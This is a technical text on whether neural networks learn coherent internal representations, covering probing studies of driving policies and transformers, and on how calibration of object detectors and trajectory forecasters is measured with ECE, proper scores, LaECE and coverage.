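Kumar and colleagues offer suggestive examples from language models. GPT-3 (2020) correctly added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers in all three trials, but got 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese wrong every time. If a model has a single procedure for adding, its answers should not depend on what it is counting. In 2025, the image generator in GPT-4o could draw an extra thumb on a man's hand but not on an ape's. They also cite work on a transformer trained on Othello moves. Researchers could read the state of the board from its activations, but later analysis found that the model computed that state using many narrow rules, such as one that applied only when a player had just moved to a particular square and two particular neighbouring squares were occupied.

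These examples involve old models and, for the sums and the thumbs, only a few trials. It is also hard to say what would count against the hypothesis. GPT-4 gets the chickens right, but Kumar and colleagues respond that more training data might have hidden the fracture without repairing it. That may be true, but then right answers don't weaken the hypothesis even though wrong ones support it. Researchers have to look inside the model to test it properly.

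In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers on artificial data whose structure they knew exactly. The task was to predict the next symbol in sequences generated by five hidden processes running in parallel. Each symbol combined the five outputs into one number between 0 and 431, so nothing in the data indicated that there were five processes.

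Keeping track of one process takes two numbers. A network that tracks the five separately therefore needs $5 \times 2 = 10$ dimensions, meaning independent directions in which its activations vary. A network that tracks every combination of their states needs $3^5 - 1 = 242$. The activations would vary little along some of those dimensions, so Shai and colleagues counted how many it takes to account for 95% of the variation. They predicted 10 for separate tracking and 135 for joint tracking, and they measured 11 in the trained network. Larger networks, which had room for all 242 dimensions, gave similar results.

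They then replaced some of the symbols with random ones, which made separate tracking less accurate than joint tracking. The networks still settled on about ten dimensions within a few hundred training steps. When the noise was heavy, the networks later used more dimensions and recovered the missing information, but with 20% of the symbols randomised, they stayed close to the compact form.

Shai and colleagues regard this as a reason for representational optimism. It is good evidence that ordinary training can separate things that are separate in the data, but it addresses only half of the hypothesis. Their measurements show where the network stores information about each process, but not how it calculates that information. A network could keep the five processes apart and still use a patchwork of narrow rules for each one, as the Othello model did.

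The data were also unusually simple, because the five processes in the main experiment were completely independent. Road users react to one another. If a cyclist swerves, for example, the driver behind brakes. A network that at first tracks the cyclist and driver separately could lose the connection between them, at least until further training restores it.

Lehman and Stanley, who co-wrote the skull paper, have since worked with Sheppard and colleagues on getting more regular representations out of gradient descent. Their method adds a second network, called a unified factored organizer, which squeezes the main network's activations through a very narrow layer and tries to reconstruct them. The main network then minimises

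$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda L_{\text{rec}}$$

where $L_{\text{task}}$ is its ordinary loss, $L_{\text{rec}}$ is the organizer's reconstruction error, and $\lambda$ sets how much that error counts. Irregular activations are harder to reconstruct, so the main network pays a penalty for them. The organizer itself learns only from the activations that it already reconstructs best. If it learned from all of them, it would gradually adapt to the irregular ones and the penalty would fade.

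When trained this way to draw a Picbreeder butterfly, some networks have visibly more symmetrical units. However, the results vary with the random starting weights, and the paper's two featured networks draw the butterfly's small body slightly less accurately. The division problems are a more objective test. The table compares training with the fastest version of the organizer to training without it. "Weight decay" is a standard penalty that keeps weights small.

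| Training method | Median steps until the network solves held-out problems | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| Weight decay only | 98,000 | 8 of 8 |
| Weight decay and organizer | 8,000 | 8 of 8 |
| Neither | 1,255,000 | 8 of 8 |
| Organizer only | 11,000 | 6 of 8 |

These are speed-ups of about 12 times with weight decay and 114 times without it. Other versions did less well, and one succeeded in only one run out of eight. In one comparison, an organizer with fixed random weights cut the median from 98,000 steps to 33,000, so some of the benefit may come from the narrow layer alone.

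Gradient descent doesn't have to produce fractured internal representations. But every run without an organizer also solved the held-out problems eventually, so in this test the regular representation shortened training without raising final accuracy. Neither the butterfly nor the division problems can show whether a more regular network would miss fewer pedestrians in snow.

### A transformer's map of New York

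In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Vafa and colleagues trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions for New York taxi journeys. The models learned to give directions between two points, and almost every turn was legal.

The street network allowed the researchers to check whether a model had learned a coherent map. The study's compression measure tests whether a model allows the same continuations after two routes that reach the same intersection and have the same destination, as it should. Its distinction measure tests whether a model separates routes that lead to different places. Models trained on efficient routes scored poorly on both measures, although their turns were nearly perfect. When the researchers reconstructed the map that one of these models implied, it contained streets running in impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist.

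Another test forced detours by occasionally replacing the model's chosen turn with another legal one, so it had to continue from a place it had not chosen. Replacing about 1% of turns cut the share of valid routes from nearly all to about two thirds. A model trained on random wandering through the city did much better, presumably because its training data included many more unusual positions.

*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), by some of the same researchers, reports a similar gap. They trained a transformer on simulated planetary orbits, and it predicted the orbits accurately. But when they trained it further to output the forces on the planets, its outputs didn't follow Newton's law of gravity.

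The taxi models were small and text-only, and a real car can look up its route on a stored map. The detour result is still relevant because a driving network that has drifted slightly off the path human drivers took is in a similar situation to a taxi model after an unexpected turn.

### Reading a driving network with a probe

A driving network's units don't form neat pictures that people can inspect. Researchers often use a linear probe instead, which is a simple classifier trained on the network's internal activations. They run the network on many examples, record the activations each time, and label each example with the fact they are interested in, such as whether a cyclist is about to turn. The probe then learns one set of weights $w_l$ for each possible answer $l$. For a list of activations $h$, it calculates the score

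$$w_l \cdot h + b_l$$

where $b_l$ is a constant, and picks the answer with the highest score. The main network doesn't change during this process. Because the probe can only add up weighted activations, its success indicates that the information was already there in an easily accessible form.

The probe's result needs a baseline. A car's present position is a good guide to where it will be in a second, so even a probe trained on the raw input will make some correct predictions. The difference in accuracy between that probe and the one trained on the network's internal representation is what the network has added.

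Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*, used this method to find out what driving policies, the networks that choose driving actions, encode about the future movements of other vehicles. One policy learned by imitating recorded human drivers, and another by reinforcement learning, through trial and error in a simulator with rewards for good results. They also examined SMART, an existing imitation-trained model that predicts the paths of several vehicles at once.

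The training data came from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, which has over 400,000 nine-second traffic scenes. The simulator could not handle traffic lights or overpasses, so about 90,000 scenes remained for the two policies. The policies received a description of the surrounding vehicles and the road layout instead of camera images, so the study covers prediction and planning but not object detection. Both policies were tiny, at 1.4 million and 1.2 million parameters. Jeon and colleagues varied the amount of data but not the size of the networks.

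For the probes, the study divided an area 100 metres across around the car into an 8 by 8 grid of cells, each 12.5 metres wide. The probe had to predict which cell another vehicle would occupy one, two, three or four seconds later. Its F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1, combines the share of its predictions for a cell that are right with the share of true cases it finds. The study averages the score over the cells, so rarely occupied cells count as much as busy ones.

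The table gives the results for the imitation policy. "Gain" is the improvement in F1 over a probe on the raw input.

| Training scenes | Rate of collisions with vehicles | Gain, 1 second ahead | Gain, 4 seconds ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 18.3% | 0.020 | 0.012 |
| 1,000 | 10.7% | 0.047 | 0.023 |
| 10,000 | 7.3% | 0.070 | 0.019 |
| 20,000 | 6.0% | 0.060 | 0.014 |
| 80,000 | 7.3% | 0.061 | 0.016 |

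Driving and prediction both improved up to about 10,000 scenes, but increasing the data eightfold beyond that brought no clear improvement in either. The probe's total F1 score for other vehicles stayed below 0.10, while a probe for the car's own future position scored above 0.50. The policy thus encoded far more about the car's future position than about the positions of other vehicles.

The reinforcement learning policy drove much better. With 10,000 scenes, it reached its destination 99% of the time and had a 2.3% rate of collisions with other vehicles. But its four-second gain fell from 0.057 with 100 scenes to −0.008 with 10,000, so by then the probe predicted the other vehicles slightly better from the raw input than from the policy's activations. As the policy's driving improved, the probe could recover less information about the more distant future from its activations.

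The policy may have discarded information it would need in a rare emergency, or it may have learned to drive well by reacting to the next second or so. The simulator's collision rate cannot show which explanation is right, because it is measured mostly in ordinary scenes.

### Empty streets and near-collisions

Jeon and colleagues also removed other vehicles at random from 10,000 test scenes. When they removed all the other vehicles, both policies left the road more often and made less progress towards their destinations, even though driving should be easier with less traffic. Nearly all the training scenes contained several vehicles, so the policies may have learned to use traffic as a clue to where the road goes. The problem shrank with more training data but did not disappear. Tests with normal traffic would not have revealed it, because the unfamiliar input here is an empty street.

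Next, they looked at the moments before collisions. If a policy anticipates danger, the probe's signal for the area around the other vehicle should rise several seconds before impact. In the imitation policy, the signal stayed weak and diffuse until the last second. The reinforcement learning policy showed a similar pattern, though this result is based on far fewer crashes.

Whether a car can avoid a crash with one second left depends on its speed, although Jeon and colleagues consider that too late. A car that immediately brakes hard, at 7 metres per second squared, can stop for a stationary obstacle one second ahead if it is travelling below about 50 km/h. At higher speeds it can't, and an oncoming vehicle leaves even less room.

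The analysis covers only episodes that ended in a collision. It compares them with the average over whole episodes, not with similar dangers that the policy avoided. One would expect late warnings in crashes, so the result helps explain how these policies fail but can't show how often they detect danger too late.

### Correcting a wrong prediction

A probe can find information that the planner never uses. Jeon and colleagues therefore changed the information and checked whether the plan changed too. In an early layer, the policy has a list of 128 numbers, $g_o$, for each surrounding vehicle $o$. They altered the list for one vehicle as follows:

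$$g'_o = g_o + \frac{\alpha}{|S|} \sum_{s \in S} w_l^s$$

Here $w_l^s$ is the probe's weights for "this vehicle will be in cell $l$ at time $s$". The formula averages these weights over the future times in $S$ and adds the average, scaled by $\alpha$, to the activations. This pushes the activations towards the pattern the probe associates with that cell. The later layers then run as usual, and another probe reads off where the car plans to go.

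In most cases, the researchers gave another vehicle a new predicted path, often one that conflicted with the car's own path, and checked whether the car's plan adapted. In the other cases, they replaced the policy's wrong prediction with the correct one.

| Policy | Plan adapted to a changed prediction | Plan improved after a correction |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 28 of 43 | 8 of 16 |
| Reinforcement learning | 32 of 53 | 5 of 5 |
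| SMART | 33 of 51 | 7 of 13 |

The plans seem to depend on the predictions. In the imitation policy, the dependence was strong when the car should change its route (20 successes out of 23) and weak when it should speed up (4 out of 15). Correcting a prediction helped in 20 of 34 cases overall, which suggests better predictions would improve some plans but leave many unchanged. In two SMART cases the paper describes, the correction sent the plan in the wrong direction.

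The numbers are small, and a method with a true success rate of 55% would still succeed in five cases out of five about once in twenty attempts. The "plan" is also only what a probe decodes from the activations. Jeon and colleagues didn't let the simulated car drive on with the corrected prediction, so they can't say how many collisions it would have prevented.

### What a probe cannot show

The intervention addresses the most familiar weakness of probes, which is that finding information in a network doesn't prove the network uses it. A failed probe also doesn't prove that the information is missing, because a linear probe finds only what it can recover from a weighted sum of activations, and the network's later layers can combine them in more complicated ways. The reinforcement learning policy may therefore encode the more distant future in a form that the probe can't recover.

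A successful probe also does not rule out a fractured representation. Researchers could decode the board state from the Othello model even though the model had computed it with a collection of narrow rules. Similarly, a probe for pedestrians could succeed on every test image while the network used one set of rules for people on pavements and another for people on crossings, and neither set worked for someone climbing out of a ditch.

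The labels also limit the result. A cell 12.5 metres wide covers more than three typical traffic lanes, so a car that stays in its lane and one that cuts in can easily get the same label. Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that the grid is coarse. Probes also test only for what researchers think to look for, so a probe for vehicles does not show whether the network represents a mattress on the road. If the network gives two different objects the same activations, no probe can distinguish them.

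Finally, a probe learns from examples, just like the network it examines. In thick fog or a foreign city, the network's activations may be unlike any the probe was trained on, and then the probe's outputs are no more trustworthy than the network's.

### Stable features and small images

Another way to judge a representation is to change the input slightly and measure how much the activations change. This needs no labels for particular facts, and it seems reasonable to expect that a network with stable activations will also be robust. *Image-Scale Robustness and Visual Recognition Performance* (Kirupakaran, 2026) tested that expectation on 20 image classifiers from seven design families by shrinking the images step by step. Image size also matters in driving, because a distant pedestrian takes up few pixels.

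For each classifier, Kirupakaran found the smallest image size at which it kept a set share of its normal accuracy, and compared this threshold with how stable its internal features were as the images shrank. The two had almost no linear relationship, with a correlation of −0.003. Accuracy on full-size images predicted the threshold much better, with a correlation of −0.89, and adding parameter count barely improved the prediction. According to the fitted line, a classifier with 70% accuracy needs images at about 74% of full size to keep that share, and one with 80% accuracy needs about 61%.

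With only 20 classifiers, the correlation for stability is very uncertain. Its 95% interval runs from −0.53 to 0.48, so a moderate relationship in either direction remains possible. The study also boils stability down to a single number per network, and it uses ordinary photographs, not road scenes. (In places it describes a higher threshold as greater tolerance of small images, although by its own definition it means less. That affects which designs it praises, but not the near-zero correlation.)

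In this test, an ordinary accuracy score was a better guide to robustness than a measurement of the model's internals. An engineer who wants to know how well a detector detects distant pedestrians should test it on small images of pedestrians rather than infer this from the stability of its features.

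## How calibration is measured

Calibration can be measured without looking inside a network, using only examples with known answers, the network's own answers, and its confidence in each. Weather forecasters had the same problem long before neural networks existed, when they needed to know whether it rained on 70% of the days for which they had announced a 70% chance. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (Lane, 2025) counts 82 major measures for classifiers and object detectors. A useless system can get a perfect score on the best-known measure, so it is important to understand what each one leaves out.

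### One thousand detections

Let $\hat{Y}$ be the class a network picks, $Y$ the true class and $\hat{P}$ the network's confidence. Perfect calibration, as Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, write it in slightly different notation, means

$$\Pr(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ between 0 and 1.}$$

For perfect calibration, confidence must equal the frequency of correct answers at every exact value, which a finite test set can't check directly. A network may output 0.7134 only once, and that answer is either right or wrong. Engineers therefore group similar confidences into bins and compare each bin's average confidence with its fraction of correct answers.

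Suppose a detector draws 1,000 boxes labelled "pedestrian" on a set of test images, each with a confidence of at least 0.5, and 780 of them contain a pedestrian.

| Confidence range | Boxes | Average confidence | Correct boxes | Share correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.6 | 100 | 0.55 | 50 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| 0.6 to 0.7 | 100 | 0.65 | 55 | 0.55 | 0.10 |
| 0.7 to 0.8 | 100 | 0.75 | 65 | 0.65 | 0.10 |
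| 0.8 to 0.9 | 200 | 0.85 | 150 | 0.75 | 0.10 |
| 0.9 to 1.0 | 500 | 0.97 | 460 | 0.92 | 0.05 |

A reliability diagram plots this table, with average confidence on the horizontal axis and the share correct on the vertical axis. A perfectly calibrated detector's points lie on the diagonal. All five points lie below it, so the detector is overconfident throughout. Lane recommends placing each point at the bin's average confidence rather than its midpoint. In the last row, the average is 0.97 and the midpoint is 0.95, so using the midpoint would make the gap look smaller than it is.

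The expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number. With $N$ boxes in total and $n_b$ of them in bin $b$, it is

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{share correct}_b - \text{average confidence}_b\bigr|$$

For the table this gives $0.1 \times 0.05 + 0.1 \times 0.10 + 0.1 \times 0.10 + 0.2 \times 0.10 + 0.5 \times 0.05 = 0.07$, or 7%.

Because of the weights, bins with many detections dominate the result, a bias that *Gradient-Based Quantification of Epistemic Uncertainty for Deep Object Detectors* (2021) mentions as a reason for using other averages. Counting every bin equally gives 8% here, and taking only the worst bin gives 10%. The choice of average matters more for real detectors than for this one, because their scores usually cluster near 0 and 1, as *Do We Still Need Non-Maximum Suppression?* (2023) points out. Bins of equal width then leave the middle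 of the diagram almost empty. A common alternative is to choose bin edges so that every bin holds the same number of detections.

Chance also adds to the ECE. If a perfectly calibrated detector produced the same confidences as in the table, it would still have an ECE of about 2% on average because of random variation in each bin. Narrower bins increase this effect because each one holds fewer boxes, but wider bins can hide real differences between confidence and accuracy. A reported ECE of 1.5% on a small test set therefore doesn't show that a detector is miscalibrated, and a difference between 1.5% and 2% may be due to chance.

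### Scores that reward honest probabilities

Two older measures avoid bins by scoring each prediction separately. Let $c_i$ be the confidence of box $i$, and let $y_i$ be 1 if the box is correct and 0 if it isn't. The Brier score, which comes from weather forecasting, and the negative log-likelihood (NLL), the usual training loss, are

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(c_i - y_i)^2 \qquad \text{NLL} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bigl[y_i \log c_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-c_i)\bigr]$$

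Lower is better for both. They are "proper" scores, meaning that a forecaster can't improve the expected result by reporting anything other than the true probability. For the Brier score, a little algebra shows why. If a box is correct with true probability $q$ and the network reports $c$, the expected penalty is

$$q(1-c)^2 + (1-q)c^2 = (c-q)^2 + q(1-q)$$

The second term doesn't depend on the reported confidence $c$, and the first is zero only when $c = q$. With $q = 0.7$, the average penalty is 0.21 for reporting 0.7, 0.25 for reporting 0.9, and 0.30 for reporting 1.

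Many reasonable-looking scores can be improved by misreporting confidence. One example is the plain distance $|c_i - y_i|$, where lower is better. If a box has a 0.7 chance of being correct, reporting 0.7 gives an average distance of 0.42, while reporting 1 gives only 0.30, so the score rewards overconfidence. Lane passes on the advice that this score isn't worth reporting.

Like the Brier score, the NLL is minimized in expectation by reporting the true probabilities, but it penalizes confident errors far more. The NLL penalty for a wrong answer is 2.3 at a confidence of 0.9, 13.8 at 0.999999, and infinite at 1, while the Brier penalty never exceeds 1. The heavier penalty seems right for safety applications, where confident errors are the dangerous ones, but it also allows one mislabelled test image to dominate the average.

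Both scores mix calibration with something else, and for the Brier score it is possible to separate the parts:

$$\text{Brier} = \text{reliability} - \text{resolution} + \text{uncertainty}$$

Reliability is the average squared gap between confidence and the share correct, so here a low value is good. (It has nothing to do with reliability in the engineering sense used elsewhere in this subject.) Resolution measures how much the share correct varies between confidence levels. Uncertainty depends only on how often the boxes are correct overall, and is largest when half of them are. If every box in the table has exactly its bin's average confidence, the parts are

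$$0.0055 - 0.0248 + 0.1716 = 0.1523$$

So miscalibration accounts for only a small part of this detector's score. Most of the score comes from confidence that doesn't separate good boxes from bad ones very sharply.

### How a low ECE can mislead

Suppose someone replaces every confidence in the table with 0.78, the overall share of correct boxes. All 1,000 boxes now fall into one bin, where the average confidence and the share correct are both 0.78.

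| Confidence attached to the boxes | ECE | Brier | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|
| The detector's own | 0.07 | 0.152 | 0.48 |
| 0.78 for every box | 0 | 0.172 | 0.53 |

The ECE has fallen to zero, although the new number contains no information about any particular box. The same thing happens with the program that always outputs "no pedestrian" at 0.9. Proper scores reveal the problem because they also measure resolution, which is zero for a constant.

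Errors in opposite directions can also cancel. The table's fourth bin holds 200 boxes with an average confidence of 0.85. Suppose 100 of them show people in daylight and 95 are correct, while the other 100 show people in shadow and 75 are correct. Overall, 85% of the boxes would be correct, so the bin's gap would be zero even though the detector is underconfident about people in daylight and overconfident about people in shadow. Lane describes a "grouping diagram" that splits each bin into two groups of inputs, chosen so that their accuracy differs as much as possible. The diagram reveals such cancellation, but it requires access to the inputs, and few people use it.

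An average can hide a large calibration error in a small group even when no errors cancel out. Suppose 980 of 1,000 boxes come from daytime scenes, where confidence and accuracy differ by 1 percentage point. The other 20 show pedestrians at night, with an average confidence of 0.90 and only 10 correct. The night-time gap is 40 points, but these boxes are 2% of the total, so they add only 0.8 points to the combined error. If each group is scored separately and weighted by size, the combined error is about 1.8 points, which most engineers would consider excellent.

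The obvious remedy is to report night-time pedestrians separately, but there are only 20 of them. Ten right out of 20 is conclusive, because a detector that was truly right 90% of the time would do that badly less than once in 100,000 tests. A score of 16 would prove little, since even a perfectly calibrated detector would get 16 or fewer right about 13% of the time.

*Multivariate Confidence Calibration for Object Detection* (2020) compared two ways of correcting a detector's confidence, one that treated all boxes alike and one that took account of where a box was in the image. Maps of the remaining error showed that the second was clearly better across the image, but the plain expected calibration error (ECE) was lower for the first, at 1.1% against 2.2%. The paper therefore proposed a detection ECE (D-ECE), which can use bins for a box's position and size as well as its confidence, though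 more bins need more data. *Beyond Classification* (2023) broke calibration down by object size and found two detectors that were equally accurate on medium-sized objects but not equally well calibrated on them.

### Whether confidence picks out the errors

Calibration is a property of groups of predictions. *Geometric Calibration and Neutral Zones for Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Class Classification* (2025) points out that a well-calibrated model can output 0.7 for both an easy example and a hard one, in which case its calibration doesn't help anyone decide which of the two to trust. That decision requires a good ranking, in which wrong answers tend to have lower confidence than right ones.

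A risk-coverage curve measures the ranking. The tester sorts all outputs by confidence, accepts only the most confident ones, and records the error rate among them (the risk). Then the tester accepts more and more outputs and repeats the calculation. Coverage is the share accepted. For the 1,000 boxes:

| Coverage | Errors among accepted boxes | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40 of 500 | 8.0% |
| 70% | 90 of 700 | 12.9% |
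| 80% | 125 of 800 | 15.6% |
| 90% | 170 of 900 | 18.9% |
| 100% | 220 of 1,000 | 22.0% |

With a perfect ranking, the risk would be zero up to 78% coverage, because all 780 correct boxes would come first. With the constant confidence of 0.78, the order would be arbitrary and the risk would stay around 22% at every coverage. The detector's risk is between these two. Another measure of the ranking is how often a randomly drawn correct box has higher confidence than a randomly drawn incorrect one. Counting ties as half, this happens 74% of the time for the detector, compared with 50% by chance.

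Ranking and calibration are separate properties, so one can change without the other. Squaring every confidence in the table lowers the ECE from 7% to 5.7% but keeps the boxes in the same order, so the risk-coverage curve doesn't change. Any correction that only stretches or squeezes the confidence scale also preserves the order, so it can't separate the 40 wrong boxes in the top bin from the 460 correct ones.

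The curve is directly useful in medicine. *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (Penso, 2025) describes systems that send low-confidence images to a physician. From the curve, a hospital can see how many errors remain among the cases it leaves to the software and how many images its doctors would have to review. A driverless car has no one to review an uncertain detection of a pedestrian, so for a car the curve is mainly evidence about whether low confidence is a useful warning.

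### When annotators disagree

All of these measures depend on knowing the right answer. For most image collections, the right answer is whatever label people gave the picture, usually the majority's choice if they disagreed.

Suppose 100 test images show a blurred upright shape at the roadside, and for each one 70% of annotators say "pedestrian" and 30% say "post". A majority vote labels all 100 "pedestrian", so a network that predicts "pedestrian" with 0.99 confidence for every image looks almost perfectly calibrated. But if each label came from one randomly chosen annotator instead, the network's predictions would match only about 70% of the labels.

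Tao and colleagues built an artificial version of this. They generated points in three clusters and trained a small network to classify them. The labels were split 70 to 30 in the middle cluster and unambiguous in the other two. They then applied temperature scaling, a standard correction that divides all of the network's raw scores by one fitted number. The correction lowered the ECE from 3.25% to 1.11% when measured against the majority labels, but raised it from 6.26% to 9.64% when measured against labels drawn from the 70-to-30 split. The fitted number was 0.62, and dividing by a number below 1 raises confidence, so the correction made the network more confident even on the points with split labels.

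The effect is smaller but still present on real photographs. CIFAR-10H is a set of 10,000 small images, each labelled by about 51 people. After temperature scaling on the majority-vote labels, a network with 97.3% accuracy had an ECE of 4.29% against individual human labels. When Tao and colleagues fitted the same correction to the full spread of human labels, the ECE fell to 1.51%. Fitting it to one randomly chosen person's label per image worked just as well. They also report much larger improvements on two sets of skin images, but they simulated the disagreement among dermatologists because there is no public record of how several dermatologists judged each image.

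I would be careful

Annotators' votes can be a poor substitute for the truth when measuring calibration on road images. Suppose 70% of annotators label each of 100 blurred shapes a pedestrian. Frames recorded two seconds later, from closer up, might show that 95 of the shapes were people, or only 40. The 70% measures how people read the images, but for driving, calibration should be measured against how often a pedestrian was there. Engineers can often get that frequency from recorded drives by using the later frames to label the blurred ones. This is harder for skin lesions, since an image has no later frame and not every patient has a biopsy.

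Labels can also be wrong. Penso concludes from experiments on medical images that wrong labels interfere more with correcting a model's confidence than with training the model.

### Boxes that are partly right

A detector can label an object correctly but put its box in the wrong place. The usual measure of fit is intersection over union (IoU), the area the predicted and true boxes share divided by the total area they cover. A box of the right size that is too far to one side by a fifth of its width has an IoU of 0.67. Testers commonly count a detection as correct if its IoU is at least 0.5.

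In its simplest form, D-ECE is the ECE of the earlier table with this rule deciding which boxes are correct. It ignores how well the correct boxes fit. Oksuz, Joy and Dokania (2023), in *Towards Building Self-Aware Object Detectors via Reliable Uncertainty Quantification and Calibration*, therefore proposed a localisation-aware calibration error, LaECE. For one class, with $n$ detections of which $n_b$ are in bin $b$, it is

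$$\text{LaECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\bigl|\text{average confidence}_b - \text{share correct}_b \times \text{average IoU}_b\bigr|$$

where the average IoU covers only the correct boxes. The final figure is the mean over all classes, which stops a common class such as cars from drowning out a rare one. If a bin has an average confidence of 0.90, 95% correct boxes and an average IoU of 0.80, its gap is 0.05 under D-ECE and 0.14 under LaECE.

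Kuzucu, Oksuz and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of Object Detectors*, drop the IoU cut-off of 0.5. In their example, two detected cars have boxes with IoUs of 0.74 and 0.48. Under D-ECE, the ideal confidences are 1 and 0, so the second car is treated as if it weren't there. Under their measure, LaECE₀, the ideal confidences are 0.74 and 0.48.

This conveys more about the boxes but changes what the score means. A perfectly calibrated score of 0.5 could describe a pedestrian who is certainly present but whose box is badly placed, or a perfectly placed box with a 50% chance of containing a pedestrian. YOLO's product of two numbers has the same ambiguity. A planner would respond differently to the two cases, so separate figures for existence and position are more useful to it.

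Detectors can also score well on one calibration measure and badly on another, so calling a detector "calibrated" means little without naming the measure. Kuzucu and colleagues fitted a simple correction to the detector Deformable DETR to minimise its D-ECE. The D-ECE fell from 12.8% to 0.9%, but the LaECE rose from 13.2% to 16.3%.

#### Scoring the boxes a car would keep

Detectors produce many boxes with very low scores, and a deployed system discards everything below some threshold. Kuzucu and colleagues object that the usual evaluation ignores this. It measures calibration on boxes scoring above 0.30, but accuracy on the 100 highest-scoring boxes in each image, whatever their scores. The accuracy measure, average precision, summarises how many boxes are correct and how many objects the detector finds as the threshold varies. Adding more low-scoring boxes tends to raise it, even though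 a deployed system would discard them. The calibration and accuracy figures therefore describe different sets of boxes, and possibly neither is the set that reaches the planner.

The choice of threshold can reverse a comparison. Of five detectors in the study, one called RS R-CNN had the worst D-ECE at a threshold of 0.30 and the best at 0.70. Kuzucu and colleagues instead choose a threshold for each detector on separate validation images and then score everything on the boxes that remain. They choose it by minimising an error that counts false boxes, missed objects and poor fit together:

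$$\text{LRP} = \frac{N_{\text{false}} + N_{\text{missed}} + \sum E_{\text{loc}}}{N_{\text{false}} + N_{\text{missed}} + N_{\text{correct}}}$$

Here $E_{\text{loc}}$ runs from 0 to 1 and measures how badly a correct box fits. A low threshold lets in false boxes and a high one causes misses, so the best threshold is somewhere in the middle. The formula gives a false box and a missed object the same weight. That may suit photographs, but a car maker would probably want to give a missed pedestrian more weight than a falsely detected one.

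For 3D detectors, *Query2Uncertainty* (2026) measures fit by distance instead of overlap. A detection gets a quality of 1 if its centre is exactly right, 0.75 if it is half a metre off, and 0 if it is two metres or more off. The error is the average difference between confidence and quality. The paper averages its results over twelve thresholds from 0.05 to 0.60 so that no single threshold determines them, although a system deployed in a car has to use just one.

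#### Objects without a score

Every calculation so far starts from a list of detections. If the detector misses a pedestrian, it produces no box and no confidence to put in a bin. The detector's ECE would still be 7% if the test images behind the first table contained another 300 pedestrians whom it never found.

Kuzucu and colleagues' results for Co-DETR, one of the most accurate detectors they tested, give an idea of the scale. At its chosen threshold it found 77.3% of the objects in a set of everyday photographs, and 89.9% of its boxes were correct. For every 1,000 objects, that means about 860 boxes, 87 of them false, and 227 missed objects. The calibration error covers the 860 boxes. (Many objects in that collection are tiny or mostly hidden, so the miss rate doesn't carry over to a pedestrian ten metres in front of a car.)

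Raising the threshold can lower the calibration error by removing low-confidence boxes, including some that contain real people. Calibration error should therefore be reported with the miss rate, measured on the same images at the same threshold.

A network can give warning of a missed object only if it estimates uncertainty for locations as well as for detected boxes. *Uncertainty Estimation for 3D Object Detection via Evidential Learning* (2024) estimates uncertainty for every cell of the bird's-eye view, so a cell with no detection can still have high uncertainty. Testers can then check whether missed objects tend to lie in uncertain cells. The method still gives no warning when the network assigns low uncertainty to a cell that contains a missed object.

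### The less likely classes

Calibration measures usually cover only the class with the highest probability. For example, a detector might give a certain kind of roadside shape 0.6 for "post", 0.3 for "litter bin" and 0.1 for "pedestrian", when 60% of these shapes are posts, 10% are litter bins and 30% are pedestrians. The top answer is right 60% of the time at a confidence of 0.6, so the detector is perfectly calibrated by the definition at the start of this section, even though pedestrians are three times as common as it predicts.

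*Hierarchies of Calibration* (2026) explains how the stricter definitions relate and gives a similar example, in which a forecast passes the usual test although its average probabilities don't match how often each class occurs. Class-wise calibration is stricter and applies the test to each class separately, so among all objects given 0.1 for "pedestrian", 10% should be pedestrians. The strictest version applies it to the whole list of probabilities at once. Lane notes that this can matter in safety-critical uses, where an unlikely outcome may have severe consequences. A car should slow down for a 30% chance of a pedestrian even if "post" is the best guess.

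*Extending confidence calibration to generalised measures of variation* (2026) suggests taking all the classes into account by using entropy, which measures how spread out the probabilities are. Entropy wouldn't help with the roadside shape, because swapping the probabilities of the litter bin and the pedestrian doesn't change it. The probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 have the same entropy in any order.

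Schröder, Schlüter and Lienkamp (2025), in *Calibrating the Full Predictive Class Distribution of 3D Object Detectors*, argue that detectors for autonomous vehicles need calibration across all classes, and they propose a measure that covers both the dominant class and the secondary ones. They tested it on three 3D detectors. For CenterPoint and PillarNet, combining an extra training penalty with a correction fitted afterwards gave the best results for both kinds of class. The same method could not calibrate the dominant and secondary classes of DSVT-Pillar at the same time. Good calibration of the dominant class therefore does not guarantee good calibration of the others, and whether a detector can achieve both may depend on its design.

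### Regions and paths

A position or a future path isn't a class, so there is no single answer to be right or wrong about. Instead, a network can output a region together with the probability that the truth lies inside it. ELLIPSE* (2026)

One method for predicting waypoints along a path uses the usual definition of calibration for such predictions: a region that holds 90% of the predicted probability should contain the true position about 90% of the time. How often the region contains the true position is called its coverage, which is different from the coverage on a risk-coverage curve.

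Suppose a forecaster makes 1,000 predictions of where a pedestrian will be in two seconds. If its 50% regions contain the true position 410 times and its 90% regions 820 times, the regions are too small and the forecaster is overconfident. Plotting the observed fraction for every level from 0 to 100% gives a curve much like a reliability diagram, and the area between the curve and the diagonal summarizes the miscalibration. *Can We Trust You?* (Feng, Rosenbaum and colleagues, 2019) plotted such a curve for a lidar detector that reported uncertainty about each object's position, and found clear miscalibration.

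Good coverage is as easy to fake as a low ECE. A region that covers the whole junction always contains the pedestrian, so testers also have to report region size. Coverage is also an average, so it can hide failures in less common cases. If 95% of pedestrians on a pavement keep walking along it, a narrow strip along the pavement has exactly 95% coverage but misses every pedestrian who steps into the road.

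Prediction regions that each contain a pedestrian's position 90% of the time may not contain the whole path that often. If four regions cover one, two, three and four seconds ahead and their errors are independent, all four will contain the pedestrian only 66% of the time. In practice the errors are related, so the true figure is probably higher, but it has to be measured.

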